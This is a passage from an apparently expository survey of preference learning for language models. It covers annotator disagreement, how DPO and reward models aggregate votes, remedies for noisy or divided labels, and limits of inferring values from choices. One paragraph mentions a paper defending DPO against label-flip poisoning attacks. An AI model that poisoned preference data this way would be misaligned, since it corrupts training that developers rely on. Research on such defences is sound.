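If A leads by 1 point, an annotator with a $k$ of 2.2 picks it 90% of the time and one with a $k$ of 0.2 picks it 55%. The two have the same taste, but a method that assumes equal consistency would make it look as if the second person hardly cares about the difference. *Formal Models of Informal Processes* (2012) warns that ignoring differences in consistency among inexperienced consumers exaggerates how much tastes vary.

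### Iced coffee, hot coffee and a lukewarm compromise

Dumoulin and colleagues simulated what happens when a model learns from two people as if they were one. One annotator likes iced coffee and the other likes hot coffee. For each comparison, the simulation selects an annotator, offers them two coffees at random temperatures, and records which coffee they prefer but not which annotator chose it.

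Temperatures run from −10 to 10. The first annotator's preferences center tightly on −2.5, and the second's are spread more widely around 2.5. Write $p_i(x)$ for how strongly annotator $i$ favors temperature $x$. The iced-coffee drinker judges 40% of the pairs and the other judges 60%, so the recorded choices follow

$$P(A \succ B) = 0.4\,\frac{p_1(A)}{p_1(A)+p_1(B)} + 0.6\,\frac{p_2(A)}{p_2(A)+p_2(B)}$$

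For comparison, a single person who likes both kinds of coffee would have the combined preference $p(x) = 0.4\,p_1(x) + 0.6\,p_2(x)$. That person and the two annotators make very different choices:

| Comparison | One person who likes both | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Iced (−2.5) over lukewarm (0) | 98% | 40% |
| Hot (2.5) over lukewarm (0) | 96% | 57% |

The trained model recovered both favorite temperatures when the choices came from one person, but when they came from two people, it produced lukewarm coffee, which neither of them liked.

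Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, with enough data, both DPO's implicit reward and an ordinary reward model rank responses by how often each one beats the alternatives in the dataset, averaged over all annotators. Social choice theorists call this average the Borda count.

In the coffee example, a coffee at −2.5 beats one of random temperature about 69% of the time, and a coffee at 2.5 about 75%. A coffee at 1.25, between the two favorites, wins about 78% of the time. The iced-coffee drinker prefers half of all temperatures to the hot coffee, while a coffee in between does fairly well with both drinkers.

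Dumoulin and colleagues repeated the experiment with text. They trained one small language model on sentences of up to 20 tokens and another on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. Each served as an artificial annotator that preferred the sentence to which it assigned a higher probability per token. A third model, trained on sentences of all lengths below 50 tokens, generated 32,768 pairs of sentences. When one of the two annotators, chosen at random, judged each pair, the model trained on these judgments wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator did. When a single artificial annotator with both preferences judged all the pairs, the trained model learned to write both short and long sentences.

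The coffee votes contain some evidence of two annotators, because the choices across many temperatures differ from those a single person would make. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two tastes without knowing who cast each vote, but they had to know the number of annotators in advance, and the method failed on sentences. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) notes that researchers do not fully understand when the groups in a mixture of Bradley–Terry models could be recovered, even from exact choice probabilities.

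Shirali and colleagues give an example in which the compromise wins because votes compress strong preferences. Three equally large groups score summaries by length:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

A summary that leads by 1 point gets 73% of a group's votes, while one that leads by 3 points gets only 95%. The medium summary therefore beats each of the others with 50.3% of the vote, even though its average score is lower. With a neutral reference model and a beta of 0.1, DPO makes a medium summary 1.14 times as likely as a short one. The policy that maximizes the average score, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, would make the short one 28 times as likely as the medium one. *The Sign Estimator* likewise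 finds that the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

### Why annotators disagree

To study why annotators disagree, Zhang and colleagues examined MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs and four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out cases with only ties and slight preferences. By this measure, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better.

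The researchers developed a list of ten causes of disagreement, in four classes, from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then classified another 50 pairs from each. Their reported frequencies, shown below, add up to more than 100% because one disagreement can have several causes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
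| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When a prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53, and either could suit a reasonable person. Another prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a server and the other imitated the server's command line, and both are fair interpretations of the request.

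The "errors" in the table are faults in the responses that annotators may miss or weigh differently, not accidental votes. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the examples, and they agreed with one another only moderately (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6). The four votes on each pair came from four different people, so the data can't show whether someone who chose the short necklace answer would choose it again. The study is good evidence that the responses differ in ways about which people could reasonably disagree, but weaker evidence about how stable those preferences are.

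Ordinary reward models favored one response nearly as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined HelpSteer2 labels, and its scores for two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one and 1.34 points when they had strong preferences in opposite directions.

Disagreement can also be lost when a language model acts as the judge. On MultiPref, one such judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which people disagreed, and in 73.1% of those on which they agreed. When people were divided between a response that complied and one that refused, it picked the compliant one 68% of the time. A dataset that stores only the judge's verdicts contains no minority votes to analyze.

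### How many answers people accept

A forced choice also can't show how many annotators would have accepted both responses. In their study of Malaysia, Chua and colleagues asked about each response separately. They took topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts and used a language model to turn them into prompts about subjects like religion, work and language. Three language models answered every prompt. Three participants then marked each answer acceptable or unacceptable and briefly explained why.

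The final data cover 20 participants, 107 prompts and 963 ratings. On 85 prompts, or 79%, at least two of the three answers had majority support. Participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of cases. For a prompt about speaking Malay in a private company, all three judges accepted practical advice about office communication, and two of them also accepted an answer that discussed the language's role in national identity. Keeping only the most popular answer would discard the one about national identity.

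Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers, or 65%. If each judge had independently accepted every answer with a 65% chance, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two answers with majority support, close to the observed 79%. The result therefore follows almost entirely from how readily participants accepted answers. It supports the view that people often find several answers good enough, but not that each accepted answer belongs to a distinct cultural perspective.

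A majority of three judges is also weak evidence that most people accept an answer, since an answer that only half the population accepts would pass half the time. The researchers selected 44 people to cover different ethnic and age groups but could use data from only 20, so the sample does not represent Malaysia. Some of the answers took the same cautious position, which would make it easy to accept two of them.

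Chua and colleagues tested whether some participants were accepting answers indiscriminately. Participants who accepted more answers sided with the majority about as often as others did (correlation −0.09), though 20 people are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The researchers think 79% is probably an underestimate, because random assignment may have sent prompts about one region or ethnic group to people outside it. The study shows what information is lost when only one winner is recorded, but not what a model would learn from such data, because the researchers did not train one.

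### What each remedy assumes

Researchers have proposed several ways to train on divided votes, which differ in how they explain the minority's votes and in what else the developer has to collect:

| Remedy | Assumption about the minority's votes | Extra information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Label-noise correction | They are errors that occur at a known rate | An estimate of the error rate |
| Reward model that predicts a distribution | They show how divisive a response is | Several votes per pair in training |
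| Mixture or group-specific rewards | They come from groups with stable preferences | Group membership, or several judgments per person |
| Worst-off-group objective | They come from groups, and the least satisfied group has priority | Comparable rewards for each group |
| Set of acceptable answers | They may favor an answer that is also good | A separate judgment of each response |

### Correcting for wrong labels

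Noise-robust DPO assumes that each label has a fixed chance $\epsilon$ of being reversed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_c, y_r) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_r, y_c)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

The second term is the DPO loss with the labels swapped. Subtracting it cancels the average effect of the reversed labels. If A receives a share $p$ of the votes, the corrected loss treats that share as

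$$\frac{p-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}$$

Suppose everyone prefers 52 over 54 as the answer to 130% of 40, but 20% of the labels are accidentally reversed. The observed vote is then 80 to 20, and the correction restores it to 100 to 0. For a 60 to 40 vote, the corrected split depends on the assumed error rate. The odds below assume a neutral reference model and a beta of 0.1.

| Assumed error rate | Vote after correction | Odds of A over B |
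|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 to 40 | 58 to 1 |
| 10% | 62.5 to 37.5 | 165 to 1 |
| 20% | 66.7 to 33.3 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 40% | 100 to 0 | No limit |

Most real annotation noise falls between 5% and 20%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. At 50%, the labels carry no information and the formula fails. The correction suits arithmetic mistakes, but if the 40% sincerely prefer B, it makes their answer rarer than ordinary DPO would.

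Label smoothing, another common adjustment, instead treats every label as partly wrong. With a 20% error rate, training on a pair that appears once stops widening the gap between the responses when the policy implicitly predicts an 80% chance that the chosen one is preferred. The robust loss never stops widening it. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) found that the robust version won significantly more comparisons than either ordinary DPO or label smoothing, including with Llama-2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge. This supports using the correction on noisy data, but doesn't show how it affects people with unusual tastes.

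More recent work accounts for deliberate sabotage of the labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) removes or down-weights selected training examples to limit the damage an attacker can do by reversing a limited number of labels. Its guarantees apply to a simplified, log-linear policy, not to a full neural network.

Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, focus more on near-even preferences than on reversed labels. They first train a separate reward model, which they call an oracle, then train the policy to match the oracle's reward differences while it also learns from the preference labels. This gave higher expected rewards than DPO on UltraFeedback and on summaries of Reddit posts. The method still assumes that one oracle can represent everyone's preferences, so it is better suited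 to cases where people share a weak preference than to cases where groups strongly disagree.

### Predicting how divisive a response is

A single score for each response cannot distinguish a pair that everyone likes equally from a pair where people have strong but opposite preferences, because both average out to a tie. Soft labels, which train on the vote share instead of a single winner, do not solve this because they only shrink the difference between the two scores (*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, 2026).

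Zhang and colleagues instead trained reward models that predict a mean and a variance for each response. Their method labels a pair a tie if the two rewards differ by less than 0.5, a slight preference if they differ by between 0.5 and 1.5, and a strong preference if they differ by more. If the difference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, about 90% of annotators should call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, about 20% should call it a tie, and 23% should strongly prefer each response.

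| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detecting disagreement, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detecting disagreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Full distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The detection score is the probability that the model rates a random pair with strong disagreement as more divisive than a random pair with agreement, so 0.5 is chance level. Predicting a variance does not reduce accuracy, but it detects disagreement only moderately well. The developer needs several graded judgments per pair to train the model, but does not need them for every new pair after training.

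*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* reports better results than other methods on simulated data and four real datasets with diverging preferences. The gains appeared in both the reward model's predictions and the trained policy's responses.

Annotators may disagree because they have different tastes or because some of them missed an error, and a high predicted variance doesn't show the reason. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive pairs from training or handling them separately, but a developer who handles them separately has to decide how.

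### Using information about who voted

If the votes come from groups with different tastes, a developer might want the policy with the highest average reward across people. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons cannot identify this policy, because the comparisons do not show how strongly each group feels. They propose remedies, each of which needs more information than the last.

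The least demanding remedy needs pairs of judgments by the same person. From these, it estimates how much A's lead over B varies between people. Write $\bar\Delta$ for the average lead and $V$ for its variance. A's expected share of the votes is then approximately

$$\sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V$$

where $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Suppose half the population prefers A by 2 points and the other half is indifferent. The average lead is 1, which would produce a 73% vote if everyone felt the same. The actual vote is 69%, from which DPO would infer a lead of only 0.8. The corrected formula predicts 68.6%, so fitting it to the votes gives nearly the right lead.

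The approximation fails when groups disagree strongly. If half prefer A by 4 points and half prefer B by 2, A's average lead is again 1 and A actually gets 55% of the vote, but the formula predicts 32%. In a small simulation with three groups, the correction did move the policy away from the compromise that DPO favored and toward the responses with the highest average reward.

A stricter method has someone from every group judge each pair and trains only on unanimous verdicts. For two groups with leads $d_1$ and $d_2$, the Bradley–Terry model gives

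$$\frac{P(\text{both prefer A})}{P(\text{both prefer B})} = \frac{\sigma(d_1)\,\sigma(d_2)}{\sigma(-d_1)\,\sigma(-d_2)} = e^{d_1+d_2}$$

The unanimous verdicts therefore give the sum of the leads, and dividing by two gives the average. But with leads of 4 and −2, the groups agree only 13% of the time, so the method discards 87% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any loss of this type that finds the right policy must ignore the pairs on which groups disagree.

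The researchers tested the method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated groups that preferred short, medium and long texts. The method raised the policy's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%, and a reward model's agreement from 89.6% to 93.9%. For each pair, the researchers drew new simulated votes until the groups agreed, and real annotators would have to supply those extra judgments.

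Group-specific reward models also use the disagreements. The developer trains one reward model per group, averages their scores and uses the average to relabel the pairs for DPO. This requires extra training and storage for each group, and the developer must know who belongs to which group. A single policy trained on the average also can't serve each group separately.

Mixture methods alternate between estimating which hidden group each annotator belongs to and training a policy for each group, a procedure called expectation–maximization. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this to replacing a single-winner election with a multi-winner one. Each group could then get the kind of response it prefers, provided the system knows which policy a new user should get. Shirali and colleagues object that such methods add considerable complexity, have no guarantee of success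 and need further assumptions before the groups can be identified.

### Giving priority to the worst-off group

An average can still neglect a small group. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) instead trains the policy for the group it serves worst. This requires comparing how satisfied different groups are, which is not possible from preference data alone.

Suppose group 1 gives A 3 points and B 1 point, while group 2 gives A 0 points and B 2 points. If we choose the response whose lowest score is higher, B wins, 1 to 0. Adding 5 to both of group 2's scores doesn't change its predicted votes, but now A wins, 3 to 1. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores avoid such reversals.

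A developer can avoid this problem by choosing a zero point for each group. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, describe a measure called minority regret, which is how much worse a group does than it would under a policy trained for it alone. Adding a constant to all of a group's scores does not change its regret. In the example, group 2's regret under A and group 1's regret under B are both two points, so the answers tie.

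Choosing the zero point is then an ethical decision, and so is choosing the groups. If the annotators who misread a question form their own group, an objective that protects the worst-off group will protect their mistake. Even Shirali and colleagues, who argue for the average, accept that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

### Keeping more than one answer

For prompts with several good answers, a developer can avoid training against a rejected response that people also find acceptable. Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025), in *DPL*, do this with ratings. Their loss combines three terms:

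$$-\alpha\log\pi(y_c \mid x) \;-\; \gamma\log\sigma\big(s(y_c) - s(y_r)\big) \;-\; \eta\log\big(1-\pi(y_r \mid x)\big)$$

Here $s$ is a score computed from the policy's own probabilities, without a reference model. The terms imitate the chosen response, contrast the two and directly suppress the rejected one. The ratings determine their weights. On a ten-point scale, a response rated at least 7 counts as accepted and one rated below 4 as rejected:

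| Ratings | $\alpha$ (imitate) | $\gamma$ (contrast) | $\eta$ (suppress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accepted | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One accepted, one rejected | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both rejected | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If two answers to "Why is the sea salty?" score 9 and 7, the model learns to imitate the higher-scoring answer, and the loss has no term that penalizes the other. The model doesn't learn to imitate the lower-scoring answer either, so that answer can still become less likely as the higher-scoring one takes up more of the probability. Nath and colleagues trained Phi-3-Mini this way and report better results than with KTO and two other preference losses. GPT-4 provided the ratings in the UltraFeedback experiment, so the experiment tested different degrees of quality, not disagreement between people.

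*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes a smaller change by extending the Bradley–Terry model to include ties, so an annotator who likes both answers equally no longer has to reject one. But ties don't help when two annotators have strong and opposite preferences.

Chua and colleagues want training to preserve the whole set of valid answers, but they offer this as a principle and don't give an algorithm. Collecting such a set would take more work, because each response has to be judged separately and from several points of view. Someone also has to decide how much support an answer needs. In their data, 79% of prompts had several acceptable answers when two of three judges had to approve an answer, but only 21.5% did when all three had to.

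### When dissent is a mistake

A method that preserves every minority vote will also preserve mistakes and guesses. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* raises the possibility that annotators have no real preference. If so, training a separate reward model for each annotator would fit their arbitrary choices more closely.

The case for correcting votes is clearest on factual questions. Annotators who chose 54 after misreading the question would not want that vote kept. The same is true of an annotator who missed a fabricated source in a well-written response and would change the vote after noticing it.

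Saravanan and colleagues use their three quantities to choose a remedy. If many people have no preference, the developer should ask for more information. Otherwise, if persistent disagreement is high, the developer should personalize, and if it is low, treat the remaining disagreement as noise. They caution that persistent disagreement does not always reflect a legitimate difference in values.

A student who always adds the two numbers would choose 170 both times, so repeated judgments would make the mistake look like a matter of taste. An explanation followed by a new vote would expose the mistake, but it requires another round of judgments for every disputed pair. It also works less well for the database prompt, where both annotators could learn from an explanation what each response does and still have no reason to change their votes.

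## What a rejected option reveals about values

Even if annotators' votes are sincere and stable, a developer still has to work out what the votes imply about what people value. A reward model makes this inference when it turns comparisons into scores. Written out, the argument behind it is:

1. People pick the better of the options offered, by their own values.
2. The learner knows what the options were.
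3. The options differ in ways that bear on values.
4. Therefore, the learned reward reflects what people value.

### Whether people pick the better response

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly annotators hold the preferences they report. Fifty people chose between pairs of responses and explained each choice on a separate page. That page showed each person, four times, the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its accuracy.

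The result makes annotators' explanations weaker evidence of why they rejected a response, but it doesn't show that the original choices were random. Participants could not see the two responses side by side when they gave their reasons, and some who missed a swap still gave reasons that fitted their first choice.

People are more reliable when they have a strong preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. Their "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on pairs judged "much better". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* also accepts that many people have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but expects more problems with questions of value. In that paper, leaving out the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for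 18.6% of prompts.

The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy, or how often it ranks pairs correctly, but this may not reveal bad labels. When Wu swapped 10% of labels at random, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Swapping about 16% halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses in a small reward model, while a larger one required about 33%. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact.

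### When the learner is wrong about the options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's choice set, the options the person could have chosen. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

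In their model, a person with values $\theta$ picks option $c$ from the set $C$ with probability

$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{e^{k\,r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{k\,r_\theta(c')}}$$

where $r_\theta(c)$ is the option's reward and $k$ measures how reliably the person picks the best one. With two options and a $k$ of 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The robot compares how well different values of $\theta$ predict the choice and updates its beliefs accordingly.

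Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the shopper scores the flashy pack 1 point above the cheap one or 1 point below. With a $k$ of 1, the shopper buys the flashy pack 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. A single purchase raises the robot's belief in a taste for flashy packs from 50% to 73%, and ten purchases raise it above 99.9%. If the robot knew that the shopper had noticed only the flashy pack, its belief would stay at 50%, because someone with either taste would have bought that pack. Because it doesn't know this, more purchases make it more confident in its mistake without telling it anything about the shopper's taste.

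Assuming the wrong choice set can even reverse the inferred values. In one simulation, a person wants a short route that avoids lava but can choose only between two bad routes, and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot wrongly assumes that the alternatives were all shorter and had less lava than the chosen route, so it infers that the person wants long routes with a lot of lava.

Freedman and colleagues sorted such mistakes by whether the best option was really available to the person and by how the robot's assumed set compared with the real one. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the real options:

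| Best option available to the person | Robot's assumed set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlaps the real set | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Partly overlaps the real set | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the last average comes from a few very bad cases. The first two rows cancel exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that a wrong choice set does no harm on average if the person would choose the same option from either set and the two sets are equally likely to be the real one. They suggest that a robot should err toward assuming too many options, because this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely.

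Preference pairs can have this problem even though they store both options. An annotator who skims one of two long responses is in the same position as the shopper who noticed one pack. A developer can also change the options after the choice, as Pan and colleagues did in one experiment when they kept the chosen responses and drew new rejected ones from the policy. Suppose an annotator picked a 900-word answer over a 1,200-word one because it was shorter. If the developer then pairs the 900-word answer with a new 300-word one, the annotator will appear to prefer longer answers. Freedman and colleagues simulated routes on small grids, so their figures don't show how often this happens with text.

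### Errors and trade-offs

The third premise concerns the difference between the two responses. Suppose a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, $r(y) = w \cdot \phi(y)$, where the weights $w$ represent what a person values. The Bradley–Terry model then uses only

$$w \cdot \big(\phi(y_c) - \phi(y_r)\big)$$

so any feature that the two responses share equally drops out. If 52 beats 54 as 130% of 40, the learner can infer that correctness has a positive weight. People with very different values would make the same choice, so it can't help tell them apart.

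A trade-off is more informative. Suppose a novelist asks for feedback on a manuscript, and one unit of candor is worth $a$ to them and one unit of comfort is worth $b$. Response A has 3 units of candor and 1 of comfort, and response B has 1 of candor and 4 of comfort. If the novelist picks A, then

$$3a + b > a + 4b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a > 1.5\,b$$

Now suppose the novelist rejects A for a response with 1 unit of candor and 6 of comfort. Then $a$ is less than $2.5b$. If neither choice was a slip, the two show that a unit of candor is worth between 1.5 and 2.5 units of comfort. If a developer had instead made the rejected response by deleting the comforting sentence from A, the choice would show only that comfort is worth something. What a choice shows therefore depends partly on how much the rejected response offers, as the alternative reading would suggest.

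People's reasons for a choice can narrow the inference further. In an example from *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, someone who says they prefer a mushroom for its color and shape may imply that its weight doesn't matter to them. Wu's experiment is a reason not to rely on such explanations alone.

Features inside reward models illustrate the difference between errors and values. *SparseRM* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal state into many features, only a few of them active at a time. On TruthfulQA, a test of true and false answers, four of the ten features most useful for predicting preferences concerned whether a statement was correct, including one that responded to "WRONG, untrue remarks". *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) looked at more varied responses and found one feature for calculation and programming and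 another for ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. The second feature shows that the reward model can recognize privacy as a topic, but not how heavily it weighs privacy against helpfulness.

The first and third premises are hard to satisfy together. People judge most consistently when one response is clearly better, but those pairs reveal little about how people weigh one value against another. Pairs with a nearly balanced trade-off reveal the most, but a single vote on them is the least reliable.

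### How much the candidates differ in values

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model never writes the religious reply, annotators can't choose it, and the data can't show that anyone wants it.

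To measure this gap, they surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four responses each, three of them selected to cover a range of values. The analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression. People in every country varied widely, although the average person was near the middle of both dimensions. They also gave the prompts to 21 language models, whose English responses were almost all secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people's scores fell in the range the models covered. The main analysis leaves out cases where people picked the fourth response, an ordinary answer from Llama, so it may overstate the gap.

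Drawing more samples did not help much. In sets of four responses from one model, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases on average, and at least one expressed survival values in 30%.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues then tested whether training could recover the missing values. They used prompts from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations about values, and a GPT-4o judge that chose whichever response was closer to a given value. With ordinary samples, even from 21 different models, DPO and two other training methods produced models that beat the original at only about the rate of chance. The researchers also asked one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". Training on these raised the win rates to roughly 70–90%. The judge applied the same criteria throughout, so the difference came from the candidates. If both responses are secular,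 even a judge that favors traditional answers has to reject one for some smaller difference.

They call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They used it to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

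Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for similarity in wording and ideas rather than in values. They gave 100 open-ended prompts to 25 models, sampled 50 responses per prompt from each model, and compared the responses using embeddings. In 79% of cases, responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

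*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures exaggerate how alike the ideas are. Two responses to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so their similarity is typically about 0.7 even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format leave some of the convergence unexplained. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. Neither study compared the models with people, who might also choose a river. The survey of values is more direct evidence for the third premise, because responses with different wording and ideas can express the same values.

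Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of 750 responses. Reward models matched the average human rating less well among responses of similar quality and among those the raters disagreed about. Some of the drop among responses of similar quality is expected, because the differences to detect are smaller.

### What separates chosen from rejected responses

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, distinguish between the preferences a dataset can measure and those its annotators express. A dataset can measure a preference for or against jokes only if some pairs contain one response that is funnier than the other. Annotators express such a preference if they tend to choose the funnier response or tend to reject it.

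The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the embeddings of paired responses, then had a language model describe each resulting feature. They applied the method to seven public datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows how some features changed a response's predicted win rate, adjusted for length. LMArena collects votes from users of a public website, and HH-RLHF is an early dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

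| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34% |

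How developers generated the responses affected what the data could measure. PRISM sampled them independently from 21 models, and its pairs differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote deliberately varied responses, the pairs differ more in content, such as whether a response recommends luxury or budget options.

Annotators tended to reject responses that brought up sustainability, but this doesn't necessarily mean they don't care about the environment. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt, and 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left. A reward model could still learn to mark down environmental advice everywhere, including where people would want it. Pairs in which sustainability was relevant would help show whether annotators disliked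 the topic or just the digression.

On LMArena, users often voted for an unsafe answer over a correct refusal. Researchers reversed the labels on 1,000 such pairs, which raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%). Accuracy on other topics hardly changed. The original labels may well have recorded what those users wanted, so the researchers were replacing the users' preferences with a safety standard.

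Averages over a whole dataset can hide such patterns. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and that about 72–73% of each group were refusals. It concludes that no single feature separates the two groups. But the refusal rates would also be equal if refusing decided every pair in which only one response refused, as long as the refusal was chosen in half of those pairs and rejected in the other half.

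### When experts write the chosen responses

A reward model can also learn to recognize who wrote a response instead of which values it reflects. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset for training a model to follow a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. Over about a year, seven scholars compared answers from several models, marked some as unacceptable, and wrote or edited better ones. In 4,899 of the 5,386 pairs (91%), the chosen response is a scholar's text and the rejected one is a model's.

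A learner could rank most of these pairs correctly just by recognizing who wrote each response. Let $w_v$ be the weight on following the framework and $w_h$ the weight on writing like an expert. The score difference is $w_v + w_h$ in 91% of the pairs and $w_v$ in the rest. If both weights start at zero and all the differences are the same size, the first training step raises $w_h$ 91% as much as $w_v$. The 487 pairs in which a model wrote both responses can help separate the two weights, but they are few. The difference in style may be smaller than the labels suggest, because the experts sometimes edited a model's answer and a language model polished the final text.

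The researchers tested the data on a 4B model, and three of the scholars judged the responses without knowing which version of the model had written them. They preferred the version fine-tuned on the experts' answers 51.3% of the time and the version without them 14.4% of the time. Adding the preference pairs made a smaller difference, 28.0% against 20.9%, which was not statistically significant, and the judges hardly agreed on that comparison. Dilution alone is unlikely to explain the weaker result. The new pairs made up less than 3% of all the preference data, but the experts' answers had a large effect even though they made up only about 0.1% of the fine-tuning data.

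Length raises the same problem as authorship. The fine-tuned model wrote 340 words on average, compared with 152 without the experts' answers, and longer responses tended to win. Responses need context and explanation to meet the framework, so the experts may value some of the extra length. Sencar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this from a simple preference for longer answers.

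Some of the rejected responses may also be good answers in another ethical tradition. One fault the experts found in the trained models' answers was "normative evasion", which included listing different perspectives without addressing the moral question. A developer who wanted a neutral assistant might choose such an answer.

### Learning from failed demonstrations

Research on robots offers another way to use a rejected option. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from someone's behavior. The learner usually looks for a policy that resembles successful demonstrations in certain features, such as speed or distance from obstacles. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains how Shiarlis and colleagues extended this to failures. Let $z_k$ be the difference between the policy's average value of feature $k$ and the average in the failed demonstrations. Their objective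 includes the term

$$\sum_k w_k z_k$$

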